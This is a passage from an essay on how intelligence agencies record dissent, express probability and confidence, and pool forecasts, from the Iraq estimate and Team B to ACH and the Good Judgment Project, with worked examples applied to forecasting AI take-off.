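The drafters also removed doubts that all the agencies shared. In the classified version, the agencies admitted that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical weapons before estimating the stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes. The public version gave an estimate of a few hundred tonnes without that warning. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the Senate committee criticised these systematic changes more sharply than any mistakes made in haste.

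### What the inquiries found

After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and no sign that Iraq had restarted the nuclear weapons programme it had abandoned after the 1991 Gulf War. George Tenet, the CIA's director, still stood by the estimate in August 2003 (CIA, 2003). He said the intelligence agencies encouraged dissent and reflected it in alternative views.

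The Senate committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. Analysts had assumed that Iraq had the weapons, then treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down evidence against it. A presidential commission added in 2005 that the vague language of estimates "may obscure situations in which the dissenting agency has more expertise than the majority". "Most agencies believe" is an example of such language, because it gives equal weight to agencies that know about centrifuges and agencies that don't.

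INR and the Energy Department were right about the tubes, and the Air Force was right about the drones, but the dissents did not cover every error in the estimate. No agency dissented in the key judgments from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also false. Readers can't learn from footnotes that an assumption is doubtful if every agency shares it.

### What changed afterwards

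In 2004, Congress required regular checks on the quality of intelligence analysis, including whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and rewrote it as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts now have to separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, name indicators that would change their judgments, and explain how those judgments differ from earlier ones. When agencies disagree significantly, analysts should tell their readers.

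The agencies also slowed down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they spent less than three weeks on the Iraq estimate and seventeen months on a 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. The Iran estimate has a good reputation for its methods, but seventeen months would be much too slow for AI. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two years later and then back again in less than seventeen months.

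The Iran estimate recorded dissent more precisely. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole programme, and their lower confidence appeared in the main text. Readers could see that these two participants accepted the same conclusion but were less sure of it, which a footnote rejecting the conclusion can't show.

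### Different numbers for the same words

Dissent is hard to record if people don't know that they disagree. Kent discovered this in 1951, after the agencies had described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his personal estimate was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

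Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all approved the wording, what probability they had meant by it. One had meant about 20% and another about 80%, with the rest in between. None of them had dissented, because the phrase was vague enough to suit everyone.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that assigned numbers to a few words. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and banned phrases like "serious possibility". His opponents, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would ignore the definitions however carefully the writers used them. Kent never got the agencies to adopt the table as a fixed vocabulary, so he had to rely on nagging people.

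ODNI's directive does what Kent couldn't. Analysts who express likelihood in words must use one of these two sets of terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
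| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Shared definitions are better than letting everyone choose their own, though they are a matter of convention. An 85% chance was "probable" in Kent's table and is "highly probable" in ODNI's. The bands also hide some disagreements and exaggerate others. A 21% chance and a 44% chance of a fast take-off are both "unlikely". Forecasters who said 44% and 46% would get different phrases, although they practically agree. Printing the number beside the word would solve both problems.

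### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts also state how much confidence they have in a judgment, which is different from how likely the event is. An ordinary coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we can be confident in that figure. If someone may have weighted the coin, and we don't know which way, the chance of heads is still 50%, but we should have little confidence in the figure because a few tosses could change it a lot.

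The Iraq estimate mixed up confidence and likelihood. It assigned moderate confidence to a single sentence claiming that Iraq didn't yet have a nuclear weapon and that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. Readers couldn't tell whether the doubt concerned the present, the forecast or both. ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences hasn't cleared up the confusion. A National Intelligence University study, using information up to April 2019, found that agencies still used different criteria for high, moderate and low confidence. Some looked mainly at the quality of the sources, while others also considered the number of assumptions or the difficulty of the question. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The study also argues that the likelihood and confidence scales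 can't be fully independent. It makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain but have low confidence in that judgment, because weak evidence shouldn't make anyone almost certain.

### The bin Laden compound

In early 2011 the CIA believed that Osama bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The president heard numerical estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there. The lead CIA analyst put it at about 95%, and several others said about 80%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%, and the most sceptical reviewers said about 40% or less.

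Obama asked why the figures differed so much. Morell answered that everyone had the same information, but those who had lived through the Iraq failure were more cautious. He thought the circumstantial case that Iraq had banned weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. Obama said the odds were fifty-fifty and later complained that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. That doesn't prove 95% was the best estimate, because events with a 40% chance also happen quite often.

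Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a president who has to decide immediately should reduce such a spread to one number. Suppose that a raid is worth 10 points if bin Laden is there and costs 5 if he isn't, and that doing nothing scores zero. With a probability *p* that he is there, the expected value of a raid is:

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

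At 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%, the raid is worth 1, 4, 7 and 9.25 points, an average of about 5.3. The four probabilities average about 69%, and at that probability the raid is also worth about 5.3 points. So if the president trusts the four advisers equally, the spread doesn't change the value of acting now. He might have good reasons to weight some of them more, or to use a cleverer rule than averaging, but he would still end up with one number.

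The spread can matter if he has time to learn more. With these payoffs, the raid is worth ordering whenever the probability is above 33%. If a month of extra surveillance could lower the estimate only to 40%, it couldn't change the decision, so there would be no reason to wait. But if raiding the wrong house lost 10 points, the threshold would be 50%, and the same surveillance might prevent a mistake. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to use confidence to tell decision-makers how far new information might move an estimate, which is much more useful than a label like "moderate".

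Their argument applies well to AI. A government that must decide today whether to fund safety research needs one overall probability of a fast take-off, however much its advisers disagree. If it could wait six months for better evidence, it would also need to know what that evidence might be and whether it would change anybody's mind, which neither an average nor a list of medians shows.

### Where COVID-19 came from

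In 2021 President Biden gave the intelligence agencies ninety days to report on the origins of COVID-19. In the unclassified summary, ODNI described how the agencies split instead of choosing a majority view and putting the rest in footnotes. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Three others couldn't settle on either explanation, and their own analysts disagreed.

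The summary also listed what the agencies agreed on, including that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. It attributed the split largely to differences in how the agencies weighed intelligence reports and scientific publications, and to gaps in both.

This format is a big improvement on "most agencies believe". Agencies could say they were undecided, so readers didn't mistake their silence for agreement. But ODNI didn't name the agencies in 2021, so readers couldn't judge their expertise. It named several of them in a 2023 report. By then the Energy Department had joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory incident, though for different reasons. The CIA was undecided in 2023 but came to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence, in January 2025. Outsiders could follow these changes because the format gives each agency a position.

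The summary still didn't show how far apart the agencies were, because it gave no probabilities. Two agencies on opposite sides could have put the same hypothesis at 55% and 45%, or at 90% and 10%. The summary also described most agencies as having low confidence that the virus "probably" wasn't genetically engineered. This put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which ODNI had banned six years earlier.

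### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, is the closest thing AI has to an NIE. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominate members of a panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers have the final say over the text. Governments therefore can't veto a sentence, as they can in the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports, or insist on a dissenting footnote, as an intelligence agency can in an NIE.

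The International AI Safety Report usually describes disagreement in the main text, without names or numbers. The 2025 edition, for example, says that some experts consider it implausible that humans will lose control of AI in the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the damage could be great. Describing these separate views is more honest than presenting a compromise that nobody holds. But readers can't tell how many experts hold each view, or whether those who know most about the subject mostly share one of them.

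The February 2026 edition treats progress to 2030 similarly. It says progress could plausibly slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. Progress could also continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. The edition gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so contributors with very different odds in mind could all accept the passage.

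"Plausible" is used here as Kent used "possible", to flag something important without putting odds on it. That would be right if the contributors had no idea of the odds, but many AI researchers are willing to give probabilities when surveys ask for them. Without changing the agreed text, Bengio could ask the contributors for their probabilities and print the answers beside the paragraph, naming those who agree to be identified.

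## Assigned critics and rival teams

A dissenting footnote can only record a disagreement that already exists. If everyone in a group shares an assumption, as the American agencies did about Iraq's chemical weapons, someone has to deliberately argue against it.

A group can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against its preferred view whether or not they believe the objections. The role began in the Catholic Church's debates over who should become a saint, where a "God's advocate" argued the other side (Varol, 2018). A red team attacks a plan, a computer system or an argument as an adversary would. In competitive analysis, two teams answer the same question from the same evidence.

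### Team A and Team B

The most famous competitive analysis took place in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work, believed National Intelligence Estimates had been underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. It proposed a rival estimate in August 1975, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). William Colby, the CIA's director, held the board off for a few months, but the board asked again in April 1976. By then President Ford faced a challenge from Republican hardliners, as Pulcini recounts in *Breaking the ONE* (2022), and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed to the rival estimate.

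The official drafters became Team A. There were three B Teams, and Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* lists their subjects as low-altitude air defence, missile accuracy, and Soviet policy and objectives. "Team B" usually means the team on objectives. Advisory board members helped choose this team, which included several well-known critics of arms control talks, among them its chairman, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its report, which the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints in part, describes its task as deciding whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. That is an odd question, because clever people can make a good case for many false claims.

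In its December 1976 report, Team B concluded that the Soviet Union already led in areas such as the number and accuracy of its long-range missiles, and that it wanted the ability to strike first, which would let it blackmail the United States. Team B also accused the official drafters, Team A, of counting weapons and neglecting intentions. By Senator Malcolm Wallop's account, Team A had come to accept that the Soviet Union might be seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, but thought it couldn't be sure of succeeding.

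Later evidence contradicted Team B's numerical forecasts. The team expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. Team B's claims about Soviet intentions are harder to check because the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war.

Wallop had a point about the official record, though. As Soviet forces grew, the drafters first judged that Moscow wouldn't try to match the number of American missiles, then that it wouldn't go far beyond that number, and they were wrong both times. But an internal CIA review in 1989 found that the estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. So the board seems to have commissioned a team with a more alarming view when the official forecasts were already too alarming. *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (Chang, 2017)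 identifies a general problem of this kind, which is that a method for countering one bias usually includes no way of telling when it has overcorrected.

The Senate committee deliberately didn't judge which team was right. It thought the two technical B Teams had been useful, with give and take on both sides, but said the choice of members for the team on objectives had predetermined the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed, arguing that it made sense to choose people who doubted the official estimates if the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been wrong. A similar exercise in 1962 would have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

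Moynihan's argument works if the aim is to collect objections, but the team's conclusion is then weak evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Soviet aims are as ambitious as Team B believes. A mixed panel might reach the alarming conclusion 80% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false, so its report should raise the reader's estimate to 73%. A team of hardliners might reach the same conclusion 98% of the time if it is true and 95% of the time if it is false, so its report should raise the estimate only to 51%. The hardliners may still have found good arguments, but the reader has to check each one.

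### Sincere and assigned dissent

A group that doesn't want to recruit committed opponents can ask one of its own members to object, but everyone knows the critic may not mean it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth ran experiments on whether this matters.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on devil's advocates. Each participant discussed a compensation case with other people whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for a high payment. This dissenter made the same arguments whether participants thought the dissent was sincere or knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. When participants listed their thoughts about the case afterwards, those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to produce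 more support for their original view instead of exploring other possibilities.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or didn't know either way. The sincere dissenter did better than all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions participants produced. Even a critic who really held the view had less effect if people knew that someone had assigned it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that this is because people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

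These were short laboratory tasks, and more ideas don't necessarily lead to more accurate forecasts. An assigned critic may also be better than some alternatives. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups had a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans built on opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan.

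### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that needs no opponent. An analyst scores every explanation against every piece of evidence, looking mainly for evidence against each explanation. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that supports what one already believes.

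Suppose an analyst wants to know how long AI will take to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Following the steps that Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) set out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, the analyst would:

1. List all the hypotheses, making sure that no two can both be true. Here they are "under a year", "one to ten years" and "longer or never".
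2. List the relevant evidence, including the absence of things one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true.
3. Draw a matrix and mark each piece of evidence as consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or highly inconsistent (II) with each hypothesis.
4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider whether the list of hypotheses is right.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis and ignore the evidence for it. An I counts as 1 point and a II as 2. If the evidence has low credibility these fall to 0.7 and 1.4, and if it has high credibility they rise to 1.4 and 2.8. The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most likely.
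6. Check whether the ranking would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and why the less likely ones lost.
8. List future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

An invented matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Credibility | Under a year | One to ten years | Longer or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI's help, a company is improving its models twice as fast as last year | Low, because outsiders can't see the data | C | C | II (1.4) |
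| AI is improving much more slowly at messy research tasks | Medium | II (2) | C | C |
| Researchers wait longer for chips than for code | Medium | I (1) | C | C |
| AI executives predict rapid progress | Medium | C | C | C |
| **Evidence against** | | **3** | **0** | **1.4** |

The executives would probably predict rapid progress whatever the truth was, so the analyst deletes that row at step 4. "One to ten years" then ranks first and "under a year" last. But if the messy tasks turn out to be a bad test, the total for "under a year" drops to 1, putting it ahead of "longer or never". The analyst now knows to investigate the evidence from the messy tasks.

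However, the winner has an unfair advantage because "one to ten years" covers so many possible futures that hardly any evidence counts against it. The rule about ignoring support can also give silly results. For example, a hypothesis with nine pieces of strong supporting evidence and one II would lose to a hypothesis with no support and one I.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, avoids both problems. It multiplies how likely each hypothesis was beforehand by how strongly that hypothesis predicted the evidence. Vague hypotheses score lower because they spread their probability over many possible outcomes, leaving little for any one of them.

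### Testing the matrix

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of training in ACH and then used it. The other half could work however they liked. Everyone had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given the size of each tribe, twelve facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and how common each feature was in each tribe. The problem therefore had a correct answer, a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe.

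| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Ranked all four tribes correctly | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested whether their conclusion was sensitive to changes | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

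(The totals differ because some of the untrained analysts didn't write down enough to score.)

ACH made the analysts more careful in some ways but no more accurate. One reason may be that it has no step for prior probabilities. Multiplying out the percentages in the task shows that an analyst who used the twelve facts perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes would have put the Acanda tribe first, at 36%. With the sizes included, the chance falls to 8%, because only one person in twenty is Acanda.

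Most of the trained analysts didn't fully follow the method, either. Only five relied solely on evidence inconsistent with the hypotheses, as they were supposed to, while nineteen also counted evidence in favour. That was probably sensible, but it means the experiment tested ACH as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

A defender of ACH could also object that the puzzle named all four hypotheses, so the method had no chance to help people think of a neglected one, which may be its greatest benefit. Dhami and colleagues reply that, although real problems are murkier, they see no reason why a method that doesn't help with an easy problem should help with a hard one. This argument is persuasive about weighing evidence but not about finding hypotheses.

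Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule and with ways of adjusting people's probabilities afterwards. Neither ACH nor the Bayesian method made people more accurate. ACH also made their probabilities less consistent with the rules of probability, such as the rule that they must add up to 100%.

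Correcting analysts' probabilities and averaging them across people both produced large gains in accuracy. For example, if an analyst gives three mutually exclusive hypotheses probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, which total 115%, subtracting 5 points from each gives 45%, 35% and 20%, which total 100%. Neither method requires analysts to think differently, but someone still has to supply hypotheses worth assigning probabilities to.

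ACH also didn't help people with correlated evidence. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note that people using ACH counted two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. An AI forecaster could easily do the same by giving separate rows in the matrix to three benchmarks that all rose because of one new model.

### The record it leaves

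Defenders of ACH can reply that, apart from any effect on accuracy, a matrix leaves a record that other people can check. A manager can see which evidence an analyst considered, and two analysts who disagree can find the cells where their ratings differ. Heuer thought this would make arguments less personal.

The experiments offer this defence limited support. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrix, so the record didn't show how they had made up their minds. But the mismatch was visible only because they had written the matrix down, and a reviewer who noticed it could have sent the analysis back.

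There is less evidence that ACH helps groups. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study of nine three-person groups that all used a shared version of the method. Every group showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the makeup of a group may matter more than whether it uses a matrix.

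Gustafson suggests in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that structured methods may explain why American and British analysts predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 while French and German analysts did not. The American and British analysts may also have had better intelligence, and we can't tell from one success which explanation is right. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) reject the common assumption that an imperfect technique must be better than nothing.

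### Commissioning a rival scenario

Anyone who publishes a fast take-off scenario and wants a serious rival scenario should look for a writer who already believes take-off will be slower. A colleague pretending to believe this would probably raise weaker objections, and readers would find them easier to dismiss. A public competition, such as the prizes for alternatives to *AI 2027*, lets writers with sincere alternative views come forward, though it may also attract people who just want the money.

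Choosing someone who believes the rival view brings back the problem with Team B, since a sceptic can be expected to write a sceptical scenario. The publisher can reduce this problem by explaining how they chose the writer and by printing the writer's probabilities from before and after the work. If a sceptic goes from a 5% chance of a fast take-off to 15%, readers learn that the sceptic now finds one more likely, which the scenario alone wouldn't tell them. Commissioning several writers with different views would also help, because a single rival can make it look as if there are only two positions. The Senate committee also wanted outside panels to be broadly representative.

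Both teams need the same evidence. If a company lets one team study its internal data, the rival should see the data too. Otherwise, readers won't know whether the teams disagree about AI or have read different things. The teams should also be evenly matched. In 1976 the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, which was a poor way to find out whose arguments were better.

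The rival should also forecast the same milestones. The advisory board and the CIA's director had agreed that Team B would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but the team spent much of its effort attacking estimates from earlier years. A sceptic could likewise fill a report with the mistakes in *AI 2027* without saying what will happen instead. Whoever commissions the report should therefore ask for 10%, 50% and 90% estimates of when an Automated Coder, a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI will arrive, under the original authors' definitions, and for the probability that each never will. A writer who thinks other milestones matter more can add them, but should still forecast these.

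## Combining several forecasts into one number

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of having a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2028 at 2%, 30% and 80%. Different standard pooling rules would combine these estimates into 37%, 30%, 25% or 16%.

| Rule | How it works | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by three | 37% | One forecaster may have the right view of AI, but nobody can tell which |
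| Median | Take the middle forecast | 30% | Extreme forecasts are often mistakes |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn the forecasts into odds, multiply them and take the cube root | 25% | Forecasters read the same evidence with random errors, and have good reasons for extreme forecasts |
| Extremizing | Push a pooled forecast away from 50%, here by raising the odds in the row above to the power 1.5 | 16% | Each forecaster has evidence that the others lack |
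| Weighting by track record | Give more accurate forecasters a bigger share of the mean | Depends on the weights | Past accuracy carries over to this question |
| Weighting by test questions | Set the weights with a test | Depends on the weights | Accuracy on the test carries over to this question |

### Means, medians and odds

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the three forecasters is right but doesn't know which. If each has a one-in-three chance of being right, the chance of an SAR is a third of 2% plus a third of 30% plus a third of 80%, or about 37%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule with an example in which two experts give the same claim probabilities of 1% and 10%. The mean of their probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 3.2%.

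The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Forecasts of 2%, 30% and 80% become odds of 0.020, 0.429 and 4. Multiplying these gives 0.035, and the cube root of that is 0.327. Converting those odds back to a probability gives 0.327/1.327, or 25%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so many forecasters call it averaging log odds.

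The choice between these rules depends largely on how seriously to take very small or very large probabilities. Suppose the first forecaster says 0.02% instead of 2%. The arithmetic mean barely moves and the median stays at 30%, but the geometric mean of odds drops from 25% to 7%. This drop is sensible if the forecaster can tell a one-in-fifty chance from a one-in-five-thousand chance, but few people have shown they can do this for new technology. If one forecaster says 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the others think.

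Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of an SAR before 2029, 10% from 2029 to 2035, and 10% later or never, while another gives 10%, 10% and 80%. Pooling each period separately produces 40%, 10% and 40%, which add up to only 90% and must be rescaled.

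The median is the rule that one eccentric forecaster can change least, but it ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle one. In a panel of three, it is just one person's forecast, so 2%, 30% and 80% have the same median as 29%, 30% and 31%.

### Why averaging helps

Averaging works because forecasters' mistakes partly cancel out. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and measure a forecaster's error as the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Then for any group:

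error of the mean = average individual error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. If an SAR arrives by the end of 2028, the three forecasters have errors of 0.960, 0.490 and 0.040, which average 0.497. Subtracting their diversity of 0.104 gives the mean forecast's error, 0.393. If no SAR arrives, the average individual error is 0.243 and the mean forecast's error is 0.139.

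This is algebra, so it holds whatever the outcome. The mean always does at least as well as the forecasters do on average, but the best forecaster can still beat it. For example, the third forecaster does far better than the mean if an SAR arrives. A group also can't reliably improve its forecast by adding people with wild forecasts, because they raise the average individual error as well as the diversity.

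Mistakes don't cancel if everyone makes the same ones. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, with errors of variance σ², and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The variance of their mean is:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Averaging the forecasts of five forecasters with independent errors cuts the variance to a fifth of one forecaster's. If their errors are correlated at 0.6, the variance falls only to 68% of one forecaster's, so the five are only as informative as 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation would never raise that figure above 1.7.

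Adding one equally accurate outsider, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first five, raises the effective number of independent forecasters from 1.5 to 2. So a panel of people who read the same posts and use the same model, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters do, would gain more from one good forecaster with a different approach than from any number of new members who share the panel's approach. Nobody can directly measure ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for take-off because there are no past take-offs to check forecasts against, but publishers can report who worked with whom.

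### Extremizing

If five people each give something a 60% chance, the pooled forecast may need to be higher than 60%. Each of them may be hedging because they know they have seen only part of the evidence. If they have all seen different parts, someone who had seen everything would be more confident than any of them.

Extremizing tries to recover that lost confidence. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula, where *p* is the pooled probability:

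new probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

This raises the odds to the power *a*. In the SAR example, odds of 0.327 raised to the power 1.5 become 0.187, a probability of 16%. An exponent of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and an exponent below 1 moves it towards 50%.

Missing evidence is one of the two reasons in the title. The other is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%, so random errors pull the arithmetic mean towards the middle. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, or odds of 9. One forecaster mistakenly triples the odds and says 96%, and another divides them by three and says 75%. Their mean is 86%, but the geometric mean of their odds is 90%. Using the geometric mean of odds fixes this second problem, but not the first. Baron and colleagues arrived at the missing-evidence explanation after finding that extremizing also improved medians, which puzzled them because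 medians don't suffer from this compression. They have also found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because people's original forecasts were much too extreme.

How far to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain this with a basket that contains one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads, so the chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip and both say 2/3, the right pooled forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, both heads, it is 4/5. The right exponent is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the forecasts are identical, so nobody could work it out from the forecasts alone.

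Extremizing, or pushing a forecast away from 50%, also makes sense only if people with no evidence would start at 50%. Suppose two forecasters both start by giving an SAR a 10% chance, and each then sees different evidence that raises their forecast to 30%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they justify a forecast of about 62%. Extremizing with an exponent of 2 would instead lower the forecast to 16%. A publisher who wants to extremize a take-off forecast would need to know where each forecaster started and how much their evidence overlapped. Usually the publisher knows neither, so it is safer not to extremize.

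### Weighting the forecasters

If one of the three forecasters has been much more accurate in the past, weighting them equally seems wasteful. Suppose the forecaster who said 30% has the best record and gets 60% of the weight, while the one who said 2% gets 30% and the one who said 80% gets 10%. The pooled forecast is then 27%. Swapping the last two weights raises it to 42%, so the choice of weights can matter as much as the choice between means and medians.

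Nobody has a track record on take-off, so the weights have to come from other questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, developed a formal way to do this. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, which the organiser can check but the experts can't look up. For each quantity, they give a value they think it has a 5% chance of falling below, one for 50% and one for 95%. The organiser then scores the experts on two things:

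- Statistical accuracy, which is how well the true answers fit the stated percentages. With 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside an expert's 5–95% ranges. A well-calibrated expert would have four or more outside about 13% of the time, but eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests.
- Information, which is how narrow the ranges are. This stops experts from doing well by giving ranges so wide that they tell nobody anything.

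An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is too low get no weight at all.

An organiser could test forecasters on their predictions of next quarter's AI benchmark scores, chip sales or company revenues. This would at least identify people whose ranges are always too narrow. But someone who is good at predicting next quarter's revenue may have no special insight into whether software alone can drive a take-off, so it would be hard to justify giving some forecasters much more weight than others based on these results.

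### What the Good Judgment Project found

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, provides some of the best evidence on pooling forecasts. Starting in 2011, it competed against four other university-based groups in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments* that it won and also beat the simple average of the crowd.

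*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) compared methods of pooling forecasts from more than 2,000 people in the project's first year. Extremizing the average helped most, with exponents between 3 and 4. An exponent of 3 would turn the mean of 37% in the SAR example into 17%. Taking the median was a close second. Giving old forecasts less weight also helped, and in most tests a forecast lost about two-thirds of its weight every couple of days. Weighting people by their scores on tests of intelligence, personality and political knowledge helped least.

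Extremizing each person's forecast and then averaging worked much worse than averaging first and then extremizing, partly because extremizing individual forecasts also exaggerated those on the wrong side of 50%.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that some forecasters were much better than others, and stayed better. The researchers put the 60 top performers from the first year into five teams for the second. If these "superforecasters" had just been lucky, their results would have fallen back towards the average, but they didn't. Forecasts were scored by their error, with zero being perfect and 0.5 being the score for always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions. In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46, only slightly better than always saying 50%, while superforecasters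 averaged 0.25. In the last week, the averages were 0.26 and 0.07.

Satopää and colleagues tried several pooling rules on 44 superforecasters and 123 events. Their scores use a different scale, on which always saying 50% would get 0.25:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Predicting the overall frequency of events (19%) every time | 0.152 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.132 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.128 |
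| A model that estimates how much evidence the forecasters share | 0.123 |

The first row is a benchmark that nobody could have used at the time, because it requires knowing how many of the events happened. The model did best, but it beat the plain mean by only 0.009. The gap between superforecasters and untrained individuals was much larger, so finding good forecasters probably matters more than finding the perfect rule for combining forecasts. The average forecast of a superforecaster team also often needed little or no extremizing. These forecasters knew a lot and had already shared it with each other, so there was little unused evidence for extremizing to recover.

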